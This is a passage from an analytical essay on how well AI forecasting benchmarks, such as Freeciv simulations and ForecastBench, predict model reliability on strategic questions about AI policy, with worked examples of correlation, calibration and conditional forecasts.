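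Nine models that the researchers examined closely had little trouble reading the reports, and all had Brier scores below 0.032 on yes/no questions about turn 60 itself. Their forecasts were much worse, with average scores from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average for the nine was 0.205 at turn 90 but 0.287 at turn 210, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though the game had fixed rules and the models had a full report. An unpredictable game can't explain a score above 0.25, so the models must have been too confident or systematically wrong.

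We don't know whether people would do better. In a pilot with ten participants and 24 numerical questions, the combined human forecast scored about the same as a forecast that gave every option equal probability.

### What a correlation of 0.43 permits

Thirty of the models had also answered ForecastBench's dataset questions, the ones that a program writes from regularly updated data series. The rank correlation between accuracy in the game and accuracy on those questions was 0.43. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same models. It is 1 if the orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is

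$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two orderings. For 30 models and a correlation of 0.43, the typical difference is about 9 places, compared with about 12 for two random orderings. A model that came tenth in the game could easily come first or nineteenth on the dataset questions. If one model beat another in the game, it had roughly a 65% chance of beating it on the dataset questions too.

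The correlation is also uncertain. A sample of 30 models gives a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.68, and the true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related, including five versions of Grok. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts of turn 90, 0.17 for turn 210, and 0.48 for turn 270, with no obvious reason for the changes.

General ability could account for most of the relationship. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy in the game correlated at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Accuracy on ForecastBench correlated with the same index at 0.68, among 23 models. If general ability were the only link between the game and the dataset questions, accuracy on the two would correlate at about 0.48 × 0.68, or 0.33. Controlling for general ability leaves a correlation of about 0.16, which is too small to distinguish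 from zero in a sample of 30. The same calculation for turn 90 leaves about 0.35, so some skill specific to forecasting may carry over at short range. These estimates are rough because the 0.68 comes from a different set of models.

A general benchmark could therefore have been about as informative to a buyer as the game. In people, however, intelligence seemed too weakly related to forecasting accuracy to explain why superforecasters also did well on logic puzzles.

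The result supports a modest transfer of rank, but it doesn't show how well calibrated the models are on open-world questions. If all 30 models became 20 points overconfident when asked about coups, their ranking and the correlation could stay the same. The study also compares a closed game with ForecastBench's dataset questions, which are the more closed half of the benchmark and aren't open-world questions.

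Lee and colleagues suggest measuring calibration more directly by running each game many times from turn 60 with different random numbers. If the Komi passed 25 cities in 70 of 100 runs, the right forecast would be close to 70%, and a forecast of 95% would be clearly overconfident even if the Komi passed 25 in the first run. The repeated runs would separate irreducible uncertainty from lack of skill, which is impossible for real events that happen only once.

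### Changing the game

Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the central bank raises interest rates. If the bank leaves rates alone, nobody can score that forecast. In a game, researchers can create the condition and see what happens. Lee and colleagues copied saved games, switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold, and let the altered games run.

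After learning of the change, each of the nine models made forecasts that were closer on average to the outcomes of the altered games than its earlier forecasts were. The improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A control with another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary forecasts, 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 when it included the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". But 0.360 is far worse than the score from always forecasting 50%. The altered games may have been harder to predict, or the model may have drawn the wrong conclusions from the change. The pilots show that conditional forecasts can be scored in a simulated world,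 but the pilots are too small to show that models make such forecasts well.

### Overconfidence about collapses

The models' largest error was setting the low end of their ranges for a civilization's treasury too high. About 10% of outcomes should fall below a calibrated forecaster's 10th percentile, but by turns 240 and 270, about half did. Treasuries tend to grow steadily until a war or collapse empties them, so the models probably erred by extending the trend.

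This finding comes from a companion paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which argues that more capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most". If that holds outside the game, ranking models by average score would mislead anyone concerned mainly with collapses, just as ranking AI weather models that way can mislead people concerned with record heat.

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) found a milder form of this overconfidence on real events. They asked 11 models 1,000 questions with numerical answers, such as the size of the year's silver shortage, and requested ranges with a 90% chance of containing the answer. The best model's ranges contained 79.1% of the answers and the worst model's 61.5%. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Models are therefore overconfident about numbers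 both in a closed game and in the news. The two studies used different models and questions, so they can't show whether the models with the worst ranges in one domain also have the worst in the other.

### Training on the news

Another way to study transfer is to train a model on one kind of question and test it on others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used news articles to generate about 52,000 training questions, such as which US state would be the first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to give an answer and a probability for each question, and rewarded both accuracy and calibration. They called the result OpenForecaster.

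After training, OpenForecaster was more accurate and better calibrated on 302 later questions from news outlets not used in the training. Chandak and colleagues also took a smaller set of questions from the Guardian and compared the model's accuracy on each section of the newspaper before and after training.

| Section | Questions | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
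| World | 20 | 21.7% | 33.3% |
| Australia | 15 | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| United States | 21 | 41.3% | 44.4% |
| Sport | 37 | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Football | 30 | 34.4% | 33.3% |

The model answered each of the 20 world news questions three times, and the gain was 7 more correct answers out of 60, which could be luck. The lack of any gain on 67 sport and football questions is somewhat firmer evidence, but it doesn't show that skill at forecasting politics fails to transfer to sport, because the training articles covered sport too. The training may have been less useful for sport. The model also had access only to articles published at least a month before the answer was due, which are little help with questions such as which of three golfers will have the best first round at the Scottish Open.

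Skill did not carry over reliably even from one question format to another. In a separate experiment, Chandak and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 open questions, 20,000 yes/no questions from a prediction market, or a 20,000-question mix of the two. Training on open questions alone raised accuracy on open questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but did not improve yes/no forecasts on Metaculus. Training on yes/no questions alone improved yes/no forecasts but had almost no effect on open ones. The mix was the only one of the three training sets that improved forecasts in both formats.

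Calibration carried over further than accuracy did. After its training on news, OpenForecaster was better calibrated on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short factual questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (academic subjects). This is the best evidence so far that calibration can transfer between tasks in an AI system. However, all three tests cover settled facts. A model may become well calibrated on facts it has learned and still be poorly calibrated on future events, such as whether a government will fall. The people who learned calibration from general-knowledge quizzes kept their new caution for months but didn't adjust it well to the difficulty of each question.

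Chandak and colleagues also tested the model on questions that run as far as 2028. Nobody can score these yet, so they checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. On one measure, violations of the rules of probability fell by 15% on average, but they rose by 46% on one of the simplest checks, whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Like the basketball analysts with their playoff series, a model can be consistent without being accurate, so this is weak evidence of how accurate its long-range forecasts are.

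Training on a single subject can bring large gains within it. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,244 company takeovers and tested it on 404 later ones. Training cut its calibration error from 0.089 to 0.039. On a Brier score that gives completed and failed deals equal weight, the system scored 0.151, compared with 0.199 for probabilities derived from share prices. Leading general models given the same background material scored between 0.201 and 0.259, so none beat the share prices and at least one did worse than always saying 50%. The specialised model was accurate enough to use within its field, but the general models' skill did not fully carry over to takeovers. Jajal and colleagues argue that tests which mix many subjects hide such failures.

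### From a simulator to real warehouses

Skill learned in a simulation can be useful in the real world if the simulation closely imitates it. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) studied this at Amazon in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*. Amazon's planners need to know how many goods will arrive at the warehouses each week, but when the company adopts a new method of ordering stock, its past records reflect the old method. They therefore built a simulator that replays real demand, prices and delivery times and calculates what the new method would have ordered. They trained one forecaster on the simulated deliveries and another, with the same design, on real deliveries from before the change. Both were neural networks for numerical data, not language models.

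The table shows each forecaster's average percentage error after two real changes of ordering method. The first change covered about 20,000 products for a year, and the second covered about 100,000 products for three months.

| | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4–10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change, trained in simulator | 13.3% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 14.8% |
| First change, trained on past records | 15.0% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 16.0% |
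| Second change, trained in simulator | 12.7% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.5% |
| Second change, trained on past records | 25.6% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 25.2% |

The advantage was within the margin of error after the first change but large after the second. In the first study, real orders for individual products tended to be only about 70% as large as those in the simulator. The forecasts of total deliveries were still useful, perhaps because errors on individual products partly cancelled out.

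This is evidence that usable accuracy can transfer from a simulation to reality, but it doesn't show that accuracy can transfer from one subject to another, since the forecaster predicted warehouse deliveries in both. The simulator supplied the close precedents that the past records lacked. When the cyclone experiment took close precedents away, the forecasts failed. Freeciv provides no comparable precedents for real politics, because it doesn't imitate any actual country.

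### Scores by subject

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) compared eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions in nine subjects. The models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026, using only pages published before then, with prediction-market sites blocked. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 58.4 on the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50. Because 62% of the questions resolved yes, always forecasting 62% would have scored 51.5. GPT-6 Astra's skill score relative to that base rate is about 0.27.

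The eight models averaged 63.2 on health, 49.8 on weather and 49.1 on culture. The benefit of searching also differed by subject.

| Subject | Questions | Change in Brier Index from searching |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 77 | +4.3 |
| Economy | 65 | +2.7 |
| Politics | 33 | +2.1 |
| Technology | 27 | +6.3 |
| Health | 24 | +4.0 |
| Sport | 17 | +0.6 |
| Culture | 16 | +5.4 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | −0.7 |
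| Weather | 13 | +4.3 |

The low score on weather, a closed-rule domain, mostly reflects the questions' horizon and choice of threshold rather than how well models understand weather. The typical question in the benchmark looked about two months ahead, not one day, and the weather questions asked whether a measurement would exceed the official normal or the previous year's value. Few forecasters could do much better than 50% on those.

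With so few questions, a single surprise can change a subject's score. All the models gave at least a 72% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. If the models' average probability was 85%, leaving out this question would raise the culture score from 49 to about 52. Weather had 13 questions, so if squared errors vary by about 0.2 from question to question, its true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 62. The question writers also had access to the open web for five subjects, including health, weather and culture, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the writers could see some outcomes.

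Searching did not help on geopolitics, and searching a news archive alone lowered the average by 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that most coverage of unsettled conflicts is commentary and competing predictions. For technology and health, a company or regulator may already have published its plans. The geopolitical result rests on only 15 questions, but it fits the findings of *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), which tested older models. Adding news articles to 25 geopolitical questions made three of four models less accurate and did not change the fourth's accuracy. The two studies disagree about culture. Searching helped the newer models on culture, but news made three of Karkar and Chopra's four models less accurate on entertainment.

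### Is sport the easy subject?

If closed rules made forecasting easy, AI systems should do best on sport. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models, without search, on 300 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. The results of the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.5, appear to support this prediction. The table compares Claude's scores with the base rate in six of the categories. Of these six, its raw Brier score was best on elections, but elections also had the lowest share of "yes" outcomes.

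| Category | Questions | Resolved yes | Claude's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 47 | 36% | 0.187 | 0.19 |
| Sport | 83 | 35% | 0.193 | 0.15 |
| Climate and weather | 9 | 33% | 0.229 | −0.03 |
| Elections | 24 | 21% | 0.172 | −0.04 |
| World | 6 | 50% | 0.262 | −0.05 |
| Cryptocurrency | 11 | 27% | 0.240 | −0.21 |

Claude answered 75% of the election questions correctly, but always answering "no" would have scored 79%. Among these categories, Claude beat the base rate only on entertainment and sport. The samples for the other four are tiny, so the differences between them mean little.

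Nel also reports that the other four models did worse than the base rate overall, but this is probably an artefact. The models were supposed to give the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% on only one of 300 questions. If its figures had been probabilities of "yes", about 40% of its forecasts would have been right, but 65% were. The figures were evidently its confidence in its own answer, whether yes or no.

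Karkar and Chopra's Brier scores seem to have the same problem. They report an accuracy of 88% and a Brier score of 0.40 for GPT-4.1 on geopolitics. A model with that accuracy could score at most 0.34 (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25), and only if it were certain of every wrong answer and gave just 50% to every right one. Accuracy is therefore the safer measure in their study.

On that measure, sport was among the hardest subjects. Without news, the four models answered 84–88% of geopolitical questions correctly but only 48–60% of those on sport. This doesn't show that they understood geopolitics better, because if 85% of the geopolitical questions resolved no, always answering "no" would have done as well. The models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

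Sport ranked near the top in one study and near the bottom in another. In the Guardian questions, the untrained Qwen model was twice as accurate on sport as on world news, but training didn't improve its accuracy on sport. Sport questions include matches between evenly matched teams, which nobody can forecast well, and long shots that almost everybody gets right. These comparisons don't show that skill in one domain transfers to another, because they report how well models did on each subject but not whether the same models did best on all of them.

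Even a weak forecaster can be useful on a subject where the existing forecasts are poor. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined four older models with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model's squared error was 25% higher than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the two reduced the error by 3.35%. The models helped more where fewer people had already made forecasts.

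## How do questions of AI strategy differ from test questions?

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) lists questions that now matter for how AI develops. Will the United States and China negotiate over AI, or race? How will the public respond to "warning shots", meaning serious accidents short of a catastrophe? Will job losses cause a populist backlash, and against whom? Will tension over Taiwan disrupt the supply of chips?

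Questions of AI strategy differ from those on ForecastBench and FutureEval in six main ways, and most differ in several of these ways at once.

| Difference | Example | Why tests include few such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2050? | Nobody can score the answer for decades |
| A choice not yet made | What would follow if the US and China negotiated over AI? | Only one of the two paths will ever happen |
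| Few precedents | How will the public respond to a serious AI accident? | Templates need a regularly updated data series |
| Rare, extreme outcome | Will a conflict over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips? | Even a large test may contain no case in which the event happens |
| Unclear settlement | How will Democrats think about the risk of extinction from AI? | Judges could not agree on the answer |
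| Forecast affects outcome | Will the US and China sign a treaty to slow down AI? | Test designers prefer events that forecasters can't influence |

### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from a side project of Tetlock's first study of experts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders and secession, such as whether Russia's border with Ukraine would change.

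Fifteen of the 47 forecasters were experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. The table gives their Brier scores. The base-rate forecast in the third column has an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated it from the actual outcomes.

| | Share that happened | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
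| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts still had a skill score of about 0.5 relative to the base rate. On questions about borders, experts did no better than anyone else, and everyone's skill score fell from about 0.36 at ten years to 0.12 at 25. So some people can forecast some political events decades ahead, but subject expertise doesn't guarantee it.

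The nuclear experts seem to have known which causes would last. One wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and named South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a short checklist would have done nearly as well. The checklist would cover whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels its survival is threatened, and whether allies, sanctions or aid could change its mind.

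This evidence is thin because the experts' success depends on about two episodes. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The researchers also chose outcomes that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that the period was calm. The politics of AI may change too quickly for the result to apply.

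One common error in long-range forecasts can be detected without waiting for the outcome. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their estimate too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the correct figures.

### Questions without precedents

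Researchers can use a simulation to measure how much precedents help, because they can create as many precedents as they like. In a second paper, from November 2026, Lee and colleagues tested 24 language models on three simulations, including Freeciv. They replayed each saved game 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of each event. They then scored each forecast by the squared difference between it and that probability, so a perfect forecast scores 0.

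On 750 Freeciv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the models averaged 0.141 and the best scored 0.103 (lower is better). A base rate taken from the other games scored 0.074. The models had a report of about 4,900 tokens on the game in question, while the base rate used nothing from it. Lee and colleagues point out that some events, such as the capture of cities, had hardly occurred by the time of the report but could be observed directly in the other games.

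Precedents helped less in Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, where 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate. But a forecaster of AI strategy is in a position more like that of the Freeciv models. An AI accident that killed many people would be a new kind of event, and the forecaster has no other histories in which to look up how the public reacted.

### Rare and extreme outcomes

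The Micropolis test included 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less. The average true probability was 1.5%, but the models' forecasts averaged between 5% and 30%, depending on the model. In Freeciv, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34% for events with an average probability of 2%.

Part of this excess arises because the researchers chose events they knew to be unlikely. Anyone who can't fully distinguish these from likelier events will give them too much probability on average. Forecasting the base rate has the same problem, so it is a fairer comparison than a perfect forecast. Sixteen of the 24 models beat the base rate in Micropolis and nine did in Freeciv, so most models had some ability to recognise rare events in Micropolis, but most did not in Freeciv.

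When asked for a quantity, the models made the opposite error and set the upper end of their ranges too low. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time. In Freeciv, they exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of real measles epidemics in US states between 1928 and 1962, where 82% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile at 20 weeks ahead. A model might therefore overestimate the chance of a named disaster and underestimate how quickly ordinary harms will grow.

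People have begun to use AI forecasters for such questions anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the probability of catastrophes. For comparison, it cites experts' estimates that AI has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. Both figures are smaller than the typical error on rare events in the simulated cities. The dashboard's models search the web and do their own research, whereas Lee and colleagues gave their models only a report and used the lowest reasoning settings where they could. The dashboard may therefore do better, but nobody will be able to check this soon.

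Even decades of waiting may not show whose probabilities were more accurate. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within 25 years at 11%, while the other forecasters said 18%. No attack came, so the experts have the better score. If one had come between 2007 and 2022, the other forecasters would have scored slightly better. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a single run of history can't show whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

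### Conditional forecasts

When an outcome depends on a choice nobody has made yet, the useful question is often how likely the outcome is under each option. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The institute's researchers told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters on these questions.

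Alexander doesn't name the models or give their scores. The closest published match, though it may not be the same test, is the Freeciv pilot by Lee and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score more than doubled when a question included a real change to the game.

In one part of the newer study, Lee and colleagues told the 24 models one true fact about a Freeciv game's future and asked them to revise a forecast. When the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten, but often by the wrong amount. On average, learning the fact did not make their forecasts more accurate. Every model did worse than a forecaster who ignored the fact and gave the base rate from other games.

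The models did better in an epidemic simulator. Each model received a report on the first 20 days of an outbreak among 5,000 people and the share of the population that would be vaccinated on day 21 (25%, 50% or 90%), then forecast the number of new infections. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their average error score was about 0.7, compared with 2.86 for that forecast. The effect of a vaccine follows well-known rules, which may be why the models handled it better than a surprise in a strategy game.

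AI systems can also forecast the effects of some real policies. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that, on 1,459 questions about the results of 36 economics papers, their forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no effect or assuming the average effect found in other papers. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the study's description was longer. But economists can measure a treatment's effect because some people receive it and others don't. There is no such comparison group for a treaty between the United States and China, which will either exist or not for everyone at once.

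### Why a conditional forecast does not give the effect of a policy

Suppose someone asks how likely an AI disaster is if the two countries sign a treaty, and if they don't. The table shows 1,000 imagined futures. AI is very dangerous in 200 of them and safer in the other 800. Governments are more likely to sign a treaty when AI looks dangerous.

| | Dangerous AI | Safer AI | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
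| Futures with a treaty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Disasters among them | 18 (30%) | 2 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Futures without a treaty | 140 | 760 | 900 |
| Disasters among them | 56 (40%) | 76 (10%) | 132 (15%) |

The treaty lowers the risk in both kinds of future, from 40% to 30% and from 10% to 5%. The correct conditional forecasts, shown in the last column, make it look harmful, at 20% with a treaty and 15% without one, because most treaties occur where AI is already dangerous. To find the treaty's effect, we have to keep the mix of futures the same. If all 1,000 futures had a treaty, there would be 60 + 40 = 100 disasters, and if none had one, there would be 80 + 80 = 160, so the treaty cuts the risk from 16% to 10%.

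In Alexander's example, a bad economy may help the Democrats win an election and then continue after it. A forecaster would then be right to expect a worse economy if the Democrats win, even if their policies do no harm. A test that scores conditional forecasts against what happened will reward this forecast, so a good score doesn't mean the forecaster is a good adviser on policy.

Forecasters can avoid this error by forecasting each kind of future separately, as the table does. Alexander reports a suggestion that AI could do this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for a machine. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method also needs the right variables. The original error would return if the forecast left out how dangerous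 AI is. Including something that the treaty itself changes, such as how fast companies build data centres, could hide part of the treaty's effect.

The many probabilities must also be consistent with one another. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models about events based on share prices and calculated how much a bettor could be certain of winning by exploiting the models' inconsistencies. If a model gave a treaty a 40% chance by 2028 but only 35% by 2030, a bettor could sell a $1 bet on the first date for 40 cents, buy one on the second for 35, and gain at least 5 cents whatever happened. The models were more inconsistent when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details could make the inconsistency ten times worse. Both findings are reasons to doubt a method that combines a thousand related forecasts.

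FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, already offers the two kinds of forecast separately. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, its customer guide, recommends conditional forecasts for circumstances outside the customer's control and a different tool for choices the customer will make. One of its examples asks when the US government will lift a restriction on an AI model, given that the restriction was a response to a real risk of foreign access. A business waiting for that model needs only the conditional forecast because it isn't trying to change the reason for the restriction.

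The guide also claims that if the two branches are nearly identical, the condition "does not actually bear on the outcome". This inference can be wrong when the condition is a policy. If only 30 of the dangerous futures in the table had a treaty, instead of 60, the conditional forecasts would be 15.7% and 15.5%, even though the treaty would reduce the risk by as much as before.

### Questions that nobody can settle

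"How will the public respond to a warning shot?" is too vague to use in a test. Someone must first decide how many deaths count as a warning shot, which country's public matters, and what counts as a response. The test question might then be "If an AI system kills at least 100 Americans before 2029, will a particular poll show 75% support for a pause within six months?" That question is clear, but its answer wouldn't show whether the public blamed foreign hackers or stopped using AI at work. If no such accident happens, the question can't be resolved.

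Test designers have good reasons to insist on clear questions. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, which criticizes questions written by language models, warns that an unclear question can produce "a probability that means next to nothing". But while questions about share prices and election results easily meet this requirement, it tends to exclude questions about changes in public attitudes or the balance of power, or narrow them to whatever someone already measures.

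Wording a question clearly can also change what the forecast is about. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports asking FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, as some philanthropists hope. Its forecast was 7%, a rival system's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. One reason given for the 7% was that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so a real fall might be impossible to demonstrate. The 7% is therefore partly a forecast about record-keeping, but a donor cares much more about the number of colds.

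A comparison between forecasters can still be valid when it's unclear how some questions should be resolved. Tetlock and colleagues tried changing the answers to some disputed questions. When they counted the border between China and India as having changed, the average error on 25-year border questions rose from 0.15 to 0.17, and the increase was roughly equal for experts and non-experts.

### Short-run indicators

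Forecasters can ask several smaller questions that bear on the big one and settle sooner, instead of making the big question precise. The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such questions about AI risk. It asked experts to draw "conditional trees", simplified diagrams of how earlier events would change the probability of later ones. The institute worked on the method from May 2022 to October 2023.

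A good indicator is one whose answer would change the forecast that matters. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance. One indicator has a 20% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 30%, while its absence would lower the forecast to 5%. Another is equally likely to happen or not, but would move the forecast only to 11% or 9%. The expected improvement in Brier score is the average squared change in the forecast:

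$$0.2 \times 0.20^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.01 \qquad 0.5 \times 0.01^2 + 0.5 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0001$$

The first indicator is 100 times as informative on this measure. A test designer who wanted only uncertain questions with clear answers might still choose the second.

The weakness of indicators is that nobody can score their link to the final outcome. The forecaster's claim that the first indicator would raise the risk to 30% is a conditional forecast about a distant event. Two people could agree on every indicator and still disagree about the catastrophe. Something like this happened in the 2022 persuasion tournament, where accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks.

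### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a rain forecast, a well-known forecast about AI policy may affect the policy it predicts. If donors believed the forecasts that gave a US-China treaty a 1% or 2.2% chance, they might stop funding work toward it and make it even less likely.

In some cases no published probability can be correct. Suppose a government will impose safety rules if the forecast chance of a serious AI accident reaches 20%. The true chance is 5% with the rules and 40% without them. Any forecast of 20% or more is then too high because it triggers the rules, and any lower forecast is too low because it doesn't. If the response is gradual, a correct forecast may exist. Suppose the true chance is 40% without precautions, and each percentage point of forecast risk prompts precautions that cut it by half a point. A correct forecast $f$ must then satisfy $f = 0.40 - 0.5f$,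 which gives about 27%.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes conditional forecasts as a remedy for predictions that influence their own outcomes. A forecast of a 5% chance of an accident with the rules and 40% without them is correct whether or not the government adopts the rules. This works only if the forecast affects accidents solely through the rules, and it would fail if a frightening number also made companies more careful. Scoring remains difficult because only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome.

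### Do people who forecast AI well also forecast politics well?

Nardo argues that if AI strategy increasingly depends on politics, a good record of forecasting AI capabilities may be a poor guide to who can forecast strategy. Some forecasters earned their reputations by taking AI trend lines seriously when others found the implications absurd. But no trend line shows whether the United States and China will negotiate, and these forecasters have a worse record on politics and culture.

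Nardo's main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote over a weekend workshop in 2021.

| Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|
| Chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves, then become agents | AI propaganda would surge |
| By 2023, revenue would cover training runs costing over $100 million | The internet would split along ideological lines |
| The largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ calculations | Censorship and personalised feeds would sort people into bubbles |
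| 2026 would be the age of the AI assistant | AI persuasion would shift people's political views |
| Chatbots would talk about their feelings, and companies would shape what they say | |

Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo wrote with a team in 2025. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

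The sample is small, Nardo picked the claims, and both scenarios share an author. The claims also don't divide cleanly into technical and political. Two of the five successes are arguably not technical, since one concerns revenue and another concerns how companies manage what chatbots say. The four failures could all come from one mistake, overestimating AI's influence on what people believe. If we count them as one failure, there are six claims, three technical and three not, so the failure would be non-technical half the time by chance.

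The survey of 421 people that Epoch AI reviewed is better evidence, because the organisers chose the questions in advance. Its median forecasts came close on several AI benchmarks but were far off on revenue and public concern. This supports Nardo's broad claim that skill at forecasting AI capabilities doesn't extend to every related question. But the forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have had little effect on GDP and employment by now.

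Nardo also argues that scenarios are becoming vaguer. *What 2026 Looks Like* described one future five years ahead. *AI 2027* looked only about two years ahead and had far more work behind it, but still gave broad ranges of dates and two possible endings. Nardo blames the growing importance of politics, which the team's models treat as an outside factor. The vagueness could also come from the much stranger events that *AI 2027* describes, or from a more careful team reporting more of its uncertainty.

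If Nardo is right, Alexander's reason for hope about the treaty is weaker than it seems. Alexander discounted the low forecasts partly because AI experts, including many safety advocates, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. The experts' clearest successes were in predicting what AI systems would be able to do, but a treaty depends on what two governments decide.

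## Do current tests overstate how reliable AI forecasters are?

A manufacturer who reads that AI forecasters have matched superforecasters might ask an AI how likely a conflict over Taiwan is to cut off the supply of chips. The argument against trusting the answer as much as a good weather forecast has four steps.

1. Tests consist mostly of questions that come up often, have plenty of data behind them and settle quickly.
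2. Strategic questions differ from these in ways that affect accuracy.
3. Skill at the test questions does not guarantee skill at strategic ones.
4. A headline score therefore overstates how reliable the forecaster is on strategic questions.

Jajal and colleagues make a similar argument about finance, warning that question sets that mix many subjects may overstate how ready AI forecasters are for professional use. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that skill on current benchmarks generalises.

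If skill might not carry over, then nobody knows how reliable the forecaster is on strategic questions. The argument still needs evidence that the forecaster does worse on those questions before we can conclude that the score *overstates* its reliability.

### How errors cancel in a calibration check

A calibration check groups forecasts by their stated probability, so it can miss errors that differ between subjects. Suppose an AI forecaster says 80% on 1,000 questions, of which 800 come from bounded domains and 200 are strategic.

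| | Forecasts at 80% | Events that happened | Error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 800 | 672 (84%) | 4 points too low | 0.136 |
| Strategic | 200 | 128 (64%) | 16 points too high | 0.256 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | None | 0.160 |

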